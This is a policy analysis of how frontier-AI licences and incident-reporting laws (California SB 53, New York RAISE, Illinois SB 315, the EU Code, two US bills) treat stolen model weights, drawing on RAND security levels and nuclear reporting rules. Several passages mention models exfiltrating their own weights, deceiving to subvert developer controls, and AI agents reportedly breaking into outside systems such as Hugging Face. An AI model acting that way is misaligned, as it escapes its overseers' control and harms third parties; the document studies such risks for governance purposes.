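# Stolen Frontier Model Weights: Reporting Duties and Licence Consequences

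## Model weights, licences and what a theft changes

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of them and the computers to run it can use and alter the model. Several proposals would require developers to get a licence before training a frontier model, meaning one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. Such a licence would need terms covering actual or suspected theft of the weights. No country appears to license frontier training yet, so drafters have to work from the proposals and from related law, chiefly the rules on nuclear material, personal data and aviation accidents.

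### Theft as copying

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, explains why a thief would want the weights more than any other part of an AI system. Training takes data, engineering skill and a great deal of computing power, and the weights are the result of all three. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights needs only the computing power to run the model and its architecture, the structure the weights fit into. RAND put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words, and the thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights. The prices date from 2024 and both models are long out of date, but theft is still attractive because running a model costs so much less than making one.

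Stealing weights means copying them, so the developer keeps its own file and customers notice no change in the service. The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, which in RAND's view makes unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent. Their size helps only if the developer is monitoring what leaves its network.

A developer cannot undo the theft of its model weights. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has argued that once weights are out, their developer can no longer revoke access, update the safety guardrails or prevent misuse (Axios, *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, 2026). He was criticising open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights on purpose. Supporters of those models see the developer's lack of control as a strength, because no single company can decide who uses them. A developer whose weights are stolen loses the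 same control, but it never chose to release them and may not know who has them.

Open models also limit how much a theft can matter. RAND noted that there is no value in guarding particular copies of a model whose weights are already public. An NDTV opinion piece, *The Great AI Rift*, mentions a widely cited estimate that the best open models trail the closed frontier by about four months. If that is right, a thief gains a few months over anyone willing to wait for a free download. However, the estimate is second-hand, and a few months could matter a lot if the stolen model can itself do AI research. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the strictest grade of weight protection, is mainly concerned with a laboratory close to automating its own research. A thief there would get a means of building the next model as well as the current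 one.

### Theft, suspicion, leaks and escapes

A licence has to distinguish several situations that news reports tend to treat as the same. In a confirmed theft, evidence shows that a usable copy of the weights reached someone unauthorised. An encrypted file taken without its key doesn't count, because the intruder can't run the model. In a suspected compromise, an intruder could have reached the weights, but nobody can show whether they were copied. Suspected compromises are probably more common, since a careful intruder leaves few traces and a developer's logs may have gaps.

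In an insider leak, someone with permission to handle the weights copies them out or passes them on. This can amount to a confirmed theft, but there may be no break-in to detect. RAND observed that measures against insiders also work against outsiders who pose as insiders or take over an employee's device, which suggests that an investigator may not be able to tell the two apart at first.

A model may also copy its own weights out of the developer's systems. Thiergart and colleagues class models that might sabotage research or "exfiltrate themselves" as a distinct form of insider threat. They expect the defences to overlap substantially with those against hostile states, and their draft contains no measures aimed at this threat alone. This is awkward for a licensing body because a working copy would be outside the developer's control, but there may be no human thief to identify.

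Distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of an existing one, is outside the scope of this report because it does not involve taking the existing model's weights.

### Licences to train

A training licence is permission that a public authority grants, with conditions, before training begins. The closest current proposals in the United States apply later. CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI*, a Reuters story of 28 October 2026, describes two of them. A Senate proposal, which lawmakers have not moved forward, would let the government block the release of unsafe models. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill of July, would let officials order companies to shut down dangerous models. Neither would do much about stolen weights, because blocking a release does not stop a thief who took the model before release, and a shutdown order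 would stop the model on the developer's machines but not the stolen copy running elsewhere.

Proposals for control at the training stage come mostly from research on how to govern computing power. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes devices that enforce rules on how AI hardware is used. Developers could need a licence to carry out very large training runs or train very capable models, and would get one by passing an audit. In a stricter version, the device would need an unexpired licence even for general use. Withholding renewal would then work as a remote off-switch, though a basic set of safe operations might still be allowed. Each licence might need signatures from all or most of a group of governments.

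*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) combines usage-based licensing, or caps on computation, with model locking. The chips encrypt the weights during training, and nobody can deploy or move the model until a third party approves and releases the key. A thief who copied the locked file would have the useless kind of copy described above. According to the paper, locking does not stop the developer from misusing the model internally. The scheme also shifts part of the security problem to whoever holds the keys.

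Other proposals start from international agreements. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that states train a model together on a shared computing cluster, and requires the project to resist espionage by other states. It also considers giving finished models to licensed entities in participating countries, which would offer access to users. Here the licence covers holding a model, and every transfer adds a site from which someone could steal it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) would instead confine the weights to a few data centres, because monitoring the use of a model works only if it covers every running copy, so a single stolen copy would defeat it. The sites would need security, including against insiders, that another party could verify, and the paper warns that protection against the most capable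 states could take many years.

In practice, a licence would govern security through a security plan. The applicant would state where it will keep the weights, who may access them, what it will log and which attackers its security should withstand. An auditor would test those claims. The licensing body would then approve the plan, with changes if necessary, and make compliance a condition of the licence. A developer that later dropped a promised control would breach its licence even if nobody stole anything. Nuclear regulators do something similar with the design-basis threat, the attacker that an operator must by law be able to defeat. AI companies already publish policies that tie safety and security requirements to a model's capabilities, but these policies are voluntary and each company can rewrite its own.

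### RAND's five security levels

A plan of this kind must state how much security is enough, and the usual terms for doing so come from RAND's 2024 report. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, sorted attackers into five classes by capability, and described a level of protection for each class. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

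| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks by more experienced hackers | Access controls, an access log, multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, logging of all sensitive interactions, tracking of copies |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, well-resourced terrorist groups, insiders | Interfaces that make copying harder, approval by several people, two independent layers of security |
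| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, logs protected in hardware, four independent layers of security |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Extreme isolation of the weights, partly with tools that did not yet exist in 2024 |

Under RAND's cautious definitions, a system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart its attackers, while at SL5 one could only "plausibly" claim this, and only for most operations. A licensee could therefore meet every condition and still lose its weights, which is the main reason for a licence to include terms on theft. The move from SL2 to SL3 also matters because RAND left insiders out of the SL2 threat model, even though it called them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

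A licensing body that wrote "SL4" into a licence would also have to add tests that an auditor can apply. RAND described its benchmarks as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and acknowledged that experts disagree about which real systems meet a given requirement.

Thiergart and colleagues have since partly done this for the top of the scale. Their draft, version 0.1 of March 2026, comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group whose contributors include security staff from AI companies. It is written as additions to NIST SP 800-53, an American catalogue of security controls that many organisations already apply. It assumes an attack comparable to 1,000 experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion, with a state's infrastructure behind them.

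The central idea is an isolated "weight enclave" inside a network with no outside connections. The enclave runs only approved and signed code, and a physical limit on outgoing bandwidth should prevent theft even when other defences fail. For example, sending a terabyte over a link of one megabit per second takes about three months, which gives the defender time to notice. The limit also obstructs legitimate work, because larger transfers between sites would have to travel on encrypted physical media. According to the draft, this could make training across several data centres infeasible.

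The Task Force wants laboratories to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to do so. Its draft leaves open whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help, and notes that commercial AI chips still lack some of the protections it calls for. A licence that required SL5 today would probably amount to a ban on training. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who was also the lead author of RAND's 2024 report, argues that this shortfall justifies a national programme to reach SL5.

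RAND has also extended the method beyond weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) proposes five parallel levels for the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. These insights are rarely held in one place, and a short conversation can reveal one. Weights are far better suited to a reporting duty because they are a single digital artifact, so a developer can in principle list every authorised copy and say who had access to it.

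### The public record

Few thefts of weights are publicly known. RAND counted one case, "and arguably two", in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. In March 2023 the weights of Meta's language model LLaMA leaked online. In January 2024 the chief executive of the French company Mistral confirmed that a model that performed nearly as well as GPT-4 had leaked.

Around 1 October 2026, Reuters reporter Alper wrote that there were still only a few known cases of stolen weights, compared with numerous reports of distillation by Chinese companies (*Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, the French version of the story). The story covered letters from Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. Khanna asked them for data on every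 known attempt by China or other hostile actors to gain unlawful access to their weights, and for details of their defences. He wrote that a theft by China could wipe out the American lead in AI, and that a theft by a hostile non-state group could endanger all of humanity. The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters, and none appears to have published a reply since.

Alper also noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their own AI agents broke into secured outside systems, and that Meta and Google had seen similar behaviour. Alper did not describe any of these incidents as a model copying out its own weights.

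Before Khanna asked, the Republican senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks wrote to nine AI companies about Chinese espionage in April 2026, according to Banks's office (*Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector*, 2026). In the letter to Amazon, quoted by Axios in *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026), they asked how many Chinese nationals had privileged access to weights, directly or indirectly, and how that number had changed.

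The record is so thin that members of Congress have to ask by letter. In its reporting on AI systems that had escaped containment, the Californian public broadcaster KQED noted that no rule in force required public disclosure as California's does for data breaches, and that other developers' silence did not show that nothing had happened. The same caution applies to stolen weights, even though some statutes require companies to report to officials in private. The known cases are also a skewed sample. Anyone can see weights posted online, whereas an intelligence service that copied a model for its own use would have every reason to keep quiet, and the victim might never find out. The small number of known thefts is therefore weak evidence that thefts are rare.

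### Five decisions for a licence

Whoever writes the licence has to settle five questions before a theft, because afterwards the developer will have strong reasons to argue for the lenient answer to each.

- When must the developer report? The deadline could start with proof of copying, or with a suspicion that may turn out to be wrong.
- Who investigates? The developer knows its own systems best and has the most to lose from what an investigator might find there.
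- Must the developer suspend training or other work on the model? Stopping does not bring the copy back, but continuing on a breached network could hand the thief the next model as well.
- Does the developer pay a penalty, and does it matter that it followed its approved security plan or that the attacker was a foreign state?
- Which other countries must hear of the theft, and how soon? The copy can run wherever there is enough hardware, including in places where the licensing body has no authority.

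## What AI laws and bills require when weights are taken

A developer with no duty to report an intrusion decides for itself whether to tell anyone outside the company. OpenAI faced that decision after a hacker got into its internal messaging systems in early 2023, as The New York Times reported in July 2024. The hacker took details about the design of OpenAI's technology from an employee discussion forum but did not reach the systems where the company builds and keeps its models. Executives told the staff and the board in April 2023, but they did not make the intrusion public and reportedly did not inform the FBI. They kept it private because the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners and because they believed the hacker was a private individual without ties to a foreign government.

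The company may well have been right about the hacker, but it reached that view alone, and no agency with intelligence on foreign hackers had a chance to check it. Since then, three American states have passed laws that make frontier developers report certain incidents, the European Union has published a code of practice with reporting deadlines, and members of the US House of Representatives have introduced two bills. None of these texts creates a licence to train, but they are the nearest thing to a draft of the reporting terms for one. They differ most on whether a theft that hasn't yet hurt anyone counts as a reportable incident.

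### California's injury condition

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places heavier duties on "large" developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident". The law's text, from AGORA's online archive of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), lists four kinds of incident. One is "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" a frontier model's weights, but only if this "results in death or bodily injury".

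The clause covers a broad range of acts, including an intruder opening or altering the file without copying it. But the injury condition excludes most of the cases that would worry a licensing body. If a foreign intelligence service copied the most capable model in the world, the clause would not apply until somebody was physically harmed. Nor would it apply to a thief who used the model to empty bank accounts, because lost money is not a bodily injury. Another part of the definition covers property damage, but only above $1 billion from a single incident and only when the harm arises in one of the ways the law treats as catastrophic.

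The condition is also hard to prove. A stolen copy runs on someone else's machines, quite possibly in another country. The developer would have to learn of an injury, connect it to its own model, and rule out that the person responsible had used the public version.

SB 53 sets a shorter, 24-hour reporting deadline for critical safety incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. A theft becomes a critical safety incident only after a death or an injury, so the deadline seems to speed up reporting only when a stolen model has already hurt someone and threatens to hurt others.

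A developer might have to report a model that used deception to get past monitoring and copy out its own weights, even if it would not have to report a person who stole them. A separate part of the definition covers a frontier model that uses deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. That part applies even if no one is injured.

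When the duty applies, the developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Cal OES's page on the law, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, links to a portal where developers and members of the public can file reports in confidence. The report need only give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description of it, and whether it was associated with internal use of the model. The developer doesn't have to name a suspected attacker, explain how the attacker got in, or state which version of the model is missing. It may amend the report when it learns more, but it doesn't have to.

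A large developer that fails to report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the penalty clause does not mention them.

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and follow a safety framework, which must describe how it secures unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer. If a thief got in because the company had dropped a control promised in the framework, the Attorney General could seek a penalty even if the theft injured nobody. The breach would be hard to discover, however, because the company would not have to report such a theft.

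An employee might report the theft of weights. The whistleblower chapter of SB 53 has its own, wider definition of a critical safety incident, which also covers a theft of weights that causes damage to or loss of property, including intangible property. A company whose own file is intact could argue that it has lost nothing, and its employees could answer that it has lost a secret. The wider definition determines which employees the chapter protects, those responsible for handling the risk of such incidents, but does not widen what the company must report. Those employees may go to the Attorney General or a federal authority if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company poses a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law's rules on frontier developers.

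### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally had a wider trigger. The version the legislature passed in 2025, as the law firm Willkie (2025) summarised it, covered incidents that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The theft of a dangerous model could have met that test before anyone used it. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to replace the whole text with California's or veto it, and she and the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, agreed on a compromise that adopted much of the Californian law. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

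That final version, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats California's clause on weights, including the injury condition. A developer must report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred, or of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one has. This deadline is shorter than California's and, as National Law Review noted, was already in the 2025 version. Reports go to a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the compromise cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of what they had been, so a first violation can cost up to $1 million and each later one up to $3 million. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

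"Reasonable belief" is an earlier trigger than proof, but in New York the developer must have grounds to believe both that someone gained access to the weights and that a person died or was injured as a result.

The new office could perhaps narrow this gap, since the RAISE Act lets it consider additional reporting requirements by rule where these would help safety and transparency. But a developer that objected to a rule on thefts that cause no injury would have a fair argument, because the legislature replaced a broader definition with a narrower one.

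Illinois came third, with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Its clause on weights is the same as in the earlier laws. The developer must report to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General within 72 hours of reasonably believing that an incident has occurred. Carahsoft, a technology supplier to governments, lists penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

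Unlike the other two states' laws, the Illinois act requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 to check, among other things, whether it follows its own safety framework. The framework has to cover the security of unreleased weights, so an auditor might find that a security control has lapsed before a thief exploits it. However, the act sets no minimum level of security, so the auditor can only judge the developer's security against the developer's own framework.

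All three states exempt incident reports from their public records laws. Officials will instead compile annual anonymised summaries, with the first due in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. These summaries will probably add little to the thin public record of stolen weights, because they exclude thefts that injure nobody.

### The European code

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, treats the theft of weights as reportable in itself. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter commit to reporting a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of becoming aware of it. The Code expressly includes the exfiltration of weights, by an attacker or by the model itself. Developers report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and where appropriate to national authorities.

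The Code allows ten days for the initial report of an incident involving a death, but five for a theft. An early warning can do more good in a theft because the breach may still be in progress when the developer notices it. After the initial report, the developer must send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

The Code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it. The EU AI Act, which is binding, requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The Act defines those incidents mainly by the harm they cause, for example to health, property or critical infrastructure. A developer that had not signed the Code could therefore argue that a theft alone is not a serious incident. The Act permits fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher,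 for breaches of the duties on general-purpose models.

### Two bills in Congress

Both federal bills would remove the injury condition. In the U.S. House of Representatives, Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) in June, and Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, in July. Neither appears to have advanced beyond introduction, so neither is binding and their terms could still change.

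The FRONTIER Act copies the states' clause almost word for word but omits the ending, so unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration, would be a critical safety incident regardless of the outcome. The developer would have to report an incident within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one had occurred. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer would also have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. A theft would qualify as an incident from the start, so the 24-hour deadline could apply before any harm occurred.

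Developers would report to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and state attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports. The listed contents are as minimal as California's, but the Under Secretary could require more by regulation. Any frontier developer that broke the reporting rules, including the smaller ones that California's penalty clause leaves out, would face a penalty of up to $1 million for each day the violation continued.

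The AI Incident Reporting Act would cover more events and give developers more time to report them. A developer would have seven days from when it knows, or reasonably believes, that reportable activity has occurred. For weights, reportable activity includes unauthorised access, theft, and evidence that someone has exfiltrated or "materially compromised" them. It also includes attempted theft, if the developer reasonably judges that the attempt had a credible prospect of success, and behaviour suggesting that a model is trying to move its own weights out of a testing environment without permission. The Secretary of Commerce would require faster reports when there is an imminent or continuing risk of serious harm.

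Moran's bill also covers some near misses. A developer would have to report a theft that did not happen if it was reasonably likely, would have posed a serious risk to national security or public safety, and was prevented only by luck or an outsider's actions. For example, the developer would have to report an intruder who gained full access to the weights server and was halfway through copying when a power cut ended the connection, even though no usable copy left the building. If the company's own limit on outgoing data had stopped the transfer, the near-miss clause would not apply, but the clause on attempts probably would.

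The AI Incident Reporting Act also defines weights more usefully than the state laws and the FRONTIER Act, which define a model weight as a single numerical parameter. Its definition refers to parameters or other internal artifacts sufficient to reproduce the model, substantially reproduce it, or enable its use. This is close to the idea of a usable copy, and it suggests that an encrypted file stolen without its key might not count as stolen weights, though the company might still have to report the attempt.

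Its reports would also have to contain much more. The developer would have to give what it knows about the suspected attacker, the method of attack, the vulnerability, the safeguard that failed, and the implications for national security, and supplement the report as it learns more. In exchange, Moran offers companies a use restriction, which would keep a report from being used as evidence against the company that filed it. A company that failed to report could have to pay up to $2 million a day.

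One weakness of the bill is that nobody would have to report until the Secretary of Commerce had decided which models and developers it covers. The bill allows 180 days for this. The FRONTIER Act instead sets its threshold in the text, at the same 10^26 operations the states use.

### Filing as a condition of operating

The FRONTIER Act would also bar large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file with the Under Secretary. A developer is "large" here if, over the previous three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The statement would identify the company, its offices, its significant owners and its contact people. The company would have to renew it every year and pay a fee. Operating without a current statement would cost up to $10,000 a day.

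New York and Illinois have enacted versions of this rule that take effect in January 2027. Under New York's RAISE Act, a large developer must renew its statement every two years, or sooner if the ownership of the model or the filed information changes. The penalty for operating without a statement is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is trivial for a company with revenue above $500 million.

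This filing requirement is close to a licence in form, because developing a frontier model without a filed statement would be unlawful. It lacks the substance of a licence, because no official has to approve the developer's security before training starts, and the filing provisions do not let an official reject a complete statement because the weights are badly protected, or withdraw it after a theft. The FRONTIER Act does use the word "license", but for the independent organisations that would assess the very largest developers.

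A legislature could turn these filings into a real licence by requiring them to include a security plan and giving the office power to refuse or suspend a licence. New York and Illinois might be able to require the plan without a new law, since both states require the statement to contain all the information that the responsible office asks for. It is uncertain whether a court would accept a demand for a full security plan under that wording, because the listed items are all about who owns the company and how to reach it.

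### One theft under six texts

Suppose someone copies a frontier model's weights on day 0. The developer, a large American company that has signed the European code, finds clear evidence of the copying on day 20. Nobody has been harmed. The table assumes that all the laws are in force and Congress has passed both bills.

| Text | When a theft of weights counts | Deadline | Maximum penalty for not reporting | Report due |
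|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Only if it results in death or bodily injury | 15 days from discovery | $1 million per violation | None |
| RAISE Act, New York | Same | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | $1 million, then $3 million | None |
| SB 315, Illinois | Same | 72 hours from reasonable belief | $1 million, then $3 million | None |
| EU Code of Practice | Whenever it is a serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days from awareness | None in the Code; fines under the AI Act | Day 25 |
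| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Always, as does mere unauthorised access | 72 hours from reasonable belief | $1 million per day | Day 23 |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | Always, as do attempts with a credible prospect | 7 days from knowledge or reasonable belief | $2 million per day | Day 27 |

Now suppose that on day 200 the developer learns that a criminal group has used the stolen model in an attack that injured a hospital patient. The three state duties would then apply for the first time. The developer would have to report to New York and Illinois by day 203 and to California by day 215, unless an imminent danger to others triggered the 24-hour rule. By then the thief would have had the model for more than six months, and the states would learn little from the report if the press had already covered the attack.

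The size of the penalties depends heavily on whether they accumulate daily. If the developer waited until day 50 to report, it would be 27 days late under the FRONTIER Act and could owe up to $27 million. Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, it would be 23 days late and could owe up to $46 million. It would owe nothing under the state laws, because they would not have required a report.

None of the six deadlines starts on day 0, the day of the theft, so a developer that takes 200 days to notice it has broken no reporting rule. This is reasonable, as nobody can report what they don't know, but it means that a report made within a 72-hour deadline can still come months after the theft. A licence would need separate terms on logging and monitoring to shorten the time before discovery.

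Most of these texts, including the bills, would probably not have covered the 2023 intrusion at OpenAI, since the hacker took messages and no weights. It might have counted as a serious cybersecurity breach under the European code. Under Moran's bill, coverage would depend on whether the hacker had come close to the weights, and according to the newspaper, the hacker had not.

### Broad and narrow triggers

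Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, make the best-developed case against the injury condition. They wrote after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal test, and concluded that the three state laws arguably did not oblige OpenAI to report the break-in. Their main objection is that a developer may have to know whether an incident involved deception, how much it raised the risk of catastrophe, or what harm it caused before it can decide whether the incident qualifies, and often only an investigation can establish these facts. They argue that a law should not make such facts a condition of reporting, because a report should help to produce them.

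They add that if a law requires reports only of disasters, the government will learn little from those reports that it could not learn from the news. They think model theft and loss of control should be reportable even when nobody has been harmed. This seems right to me for theft in particular.

 

An early report lets officials warn others, look for the copy and protect the next model. These steps are more useful before the thief starts using the weights.

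There is also a reasonable case for narrow triggers. Outsiders can check whether someone was injured, but a trigger as broad as "unauthorized access" can cover trivial events. The FRONTIER Act has no threshold of seriousness, so an engineer who opened a weights file a day after her permission expired would seem to set off the 72-hour deadline. If companies reported every such lapse, officials might miss the report that mattered. Reporting also creates a security risk, because intruders would want government records of how AI companies' defences were breached. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that disclosing incident reports could threaten public safety.

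A broad reporting duty may also discourage companies from looking for incidents, because a developer that monitors its weights closely will find and report more of them than a careless competitor. Arnold and Llerena see a similar problem with risk assessments, since a company gains by skipping the assessment or doing it badly if nothing else can trigger a duty to report. They propose minimum requirements for the assessment, and a licence could set similar requirements for monitoring.

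These objections are mostly about how much a company must report and who can read it, and neither depends on whether someone has died. When a full report would hinder an urgent response, Arnold and Llerena suggest sending a simple notice first and the details later. They also accept slower deadlines for most incidents. The worry about trivial reports is harder to dismiss, but a test of seriousness would address it better than requiring an injury before a report is due. Moran's "credible prospect" is one such test, although the company would make the first judgement.

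A report also has to reach someone who can act on it. Arnold and Llerena warn that information is of little use to a state agency with limited authority, and that the federal government will usually lead on threats to national security. The three state laws allow officials to pass incident reports to federal authorities but do not require it. Even if a theft met the injury condition, the FBI might therefore learn of it only if an emergency management office or a financial regulator chose to forward the report.

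## The case for treating weights like nuclear material

None of the three state laws requires a report when someone has stolen a frontier model but has not yet injured anyone. American nuclear rules, by contrast, require a company that holds a gram or more of plutonium to telephone the regulator within an hour of discovering a theft of any of it, even if nobody is hurt.

The argument for applying such rules to weights starts from the possibility that a stolen model could help someone kill a great many people, for example by guiding the production of a biological weapon. The people at risk cannot protect themselves against the theft, because they don't know where the weights are and cannot inspect the developer's security. The developer can track the weights and check its own security, and it chose to create the weights and makes money from them. It should therefore know where every copy is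 at all times, report any loss at once, and answer for that loss. A developer that doesn't know how many copies exist has already failed in this duty, even if none was stolen.

This argument depends on a model being dangerous enough to justify such treatment, and many models will not be. Nuclear regulators deal with a similar problem by grading materials. The strictest American rules, for Category I, start at five kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, and the rules are lighter for smaller quantities or less enriched uranium. A licensing body could grade models by tested capability in the same way, although dangerous capabilities would be much harder to measure than the mass of uranium.

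### The one-hour report

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian nuclear material in the United States. Its main rule on theft covers special nuclear material, which means plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium. The rule, *Reports of loss or theft or attempted theft or unauthorized production* (eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations), requires a licensee to report any loss, and any actual or attempted theft or other unlawful diversion, within one hour of discovering it. The licensee must use a dedicated emergency line if it has one, and otherwise any method that gets the report to the NRC's operations centre within the hour.

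The rule makes an exception for inventory differences, the gaps between the amount of material recorded in the books and the amount the licensee measures on site. These gaps are routine in a plant that handles powders and liquids, and most have innocent causes. If every gap started the one-hour deadline, the operations centre would receive frequent reports of gaps caused by imprecise scales.

A one-hour reporting deadline makes sense for stolen plutonium because the thief has to carry it somewhere. Police can close roads, and border guards can check for radiation. Weights can travel much faster. A terabyte takes about 13 minutes to transfer at ten gigabits per second, so the thief might finish before the developer reports the theft. Early reporting would still help if the transfer was slow, the intruder was still inside the network, or officials could reach the server that received the file.

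### Deadlines that depend on the event

A separate set of rules covers attacks, break-ins and security failures. Until 2023 licensees had to report all of these within an hour. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Enhanced Weapons, Firearms Background Checks, and Security Event Notifications* (2023) replaced the single deadline with several, depending on the event's seriousness. The table summarises the current deadlines for facilities, from eCFR's *Security Notifications, Reports, and Recordkeeping*, alongside possible equivalents at an AI developer.

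| Deadline | Nuclear event | Comparable event for weights |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | The site responds to an actual or imminent attack, or officials warn of one within 12 hours | An intruder is copying the weights now |
| 1 hour | There is reason to believe that someone stole material, or tried or threatened to | Logs suggest that someone copied the weights or tried to |
| 4 hours | An unauthorised person enters a protected area or tries to, or staff find a weakness that could defeat the site's defences | An intruder enters the network that holds the weights, with no sign of copying |
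| 8 hours | A security failure could let someone in unnoticed, and the site did not put a substitute in place in time | The access log stops working and nothing replaces it |
| 24 hours, in the site's own records | The same failure, but with a substitute in place in time | The access log stops working, but a second log covers the gap |

A licensee must report a theft when it has "reason to believe" that one occurred, so it cannot wait for proof. In the first call about an attack in progress, the licensee only has to name the site, describe the type of attack and say whether it is imminent, under way or over. It may call the local police first if it needs help. The NRC can then ask the licensee to keep a telephone line open, staffed by someone who knows the site's security or operations.

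The licensee must give the NRC a fuller account within 60 days, explaining the root cause, any human errors, whether similar events had happened before, and what it has done to prevent another. This is far more than the short description that California requires from AI developers, and it doesn't delay the initial warning because it is due later.

A nuclear licensee that raises a false alarm can retract the report by telephoning again and explaining why. If it retracts before filing the written report, it no longer has to file one. A similar rule would ease some of the worry about broad reporting triggers for AI companies, since reporting early does a company little harm if it can withdraw the report. Developers would still have to trust the licensing body not to hold withdrawn reports against them.

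The NRC also requires reports of suspicious activity that may come before an attack, such as someone watching a site or pressing employees for details of its security. Most of the sites concerned have four hours to assess the activity and report it to the local police, then the FBI, then the NRC. An AI developer might report in the same order if a stranger offered one of its engineers money for a description of the servers that hold its weights.

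### Lost radioactive material

Hospitals, factories and laboratories hold radioactive material that is useless for a bomb but can still injure people. eCFR's *Reports* sets slower deadlines for this material, depending on the amount. The regulations list a reference quantity for each substance. A licensee must telephone immediately if at least 1,000 times that quantity is lost, stolen or missing and it appears that people outside the controlled area could be exposed. The licensee has 30 days to report other losses if more than ten times the reference quantity is still missing by then.

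The licensee must send a written report within 30 days of the telephone report. The written report describes the material, the circumstances of the loss, where the material probably is, any exposure of people to radiation, efforts to recover the material, and steps to prevent another loss. If the licensee later learns anything substantial, it must report that within 30 days of learning it.

The immediate deadline depends on possible rather than actual harm. A legislature that wanted to keep some link to harm could replace California's injury condition with this wording, and a developer would then have to report the theft of a dangerous model before anybody had used it. The developer would have to judge what a thief could do with the model, which is easier than tracing an injury back to a stolen copy.

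### The revisions of 2026

President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in May 2025 to rewrite its regulations and reduce unnecessary burdens. The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a deregulatory proposal published on 26 June, is the part of that rewrite that most affects reports of theft. It would, for instance, drop the requirement for at least ten armed responders at a power reactor. The NRC estimates that the proposal would save industry and the agency between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years.

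The NRC would still require theft and attempted theft to be reported within one hour, and would extend this requirement to spent fuel and high-level waste taken from a facility. It would still require a written report after a theft, but no longer after 15-minute and 8-hour notices, because its inspectors follow up attacks on site and can review minor failures at their next visit. The agency was under orders to cut requirements but chose to extend the one-hour report, which suggests that prompt notice of a theft is a small burden compared with the rest of nuclear security.

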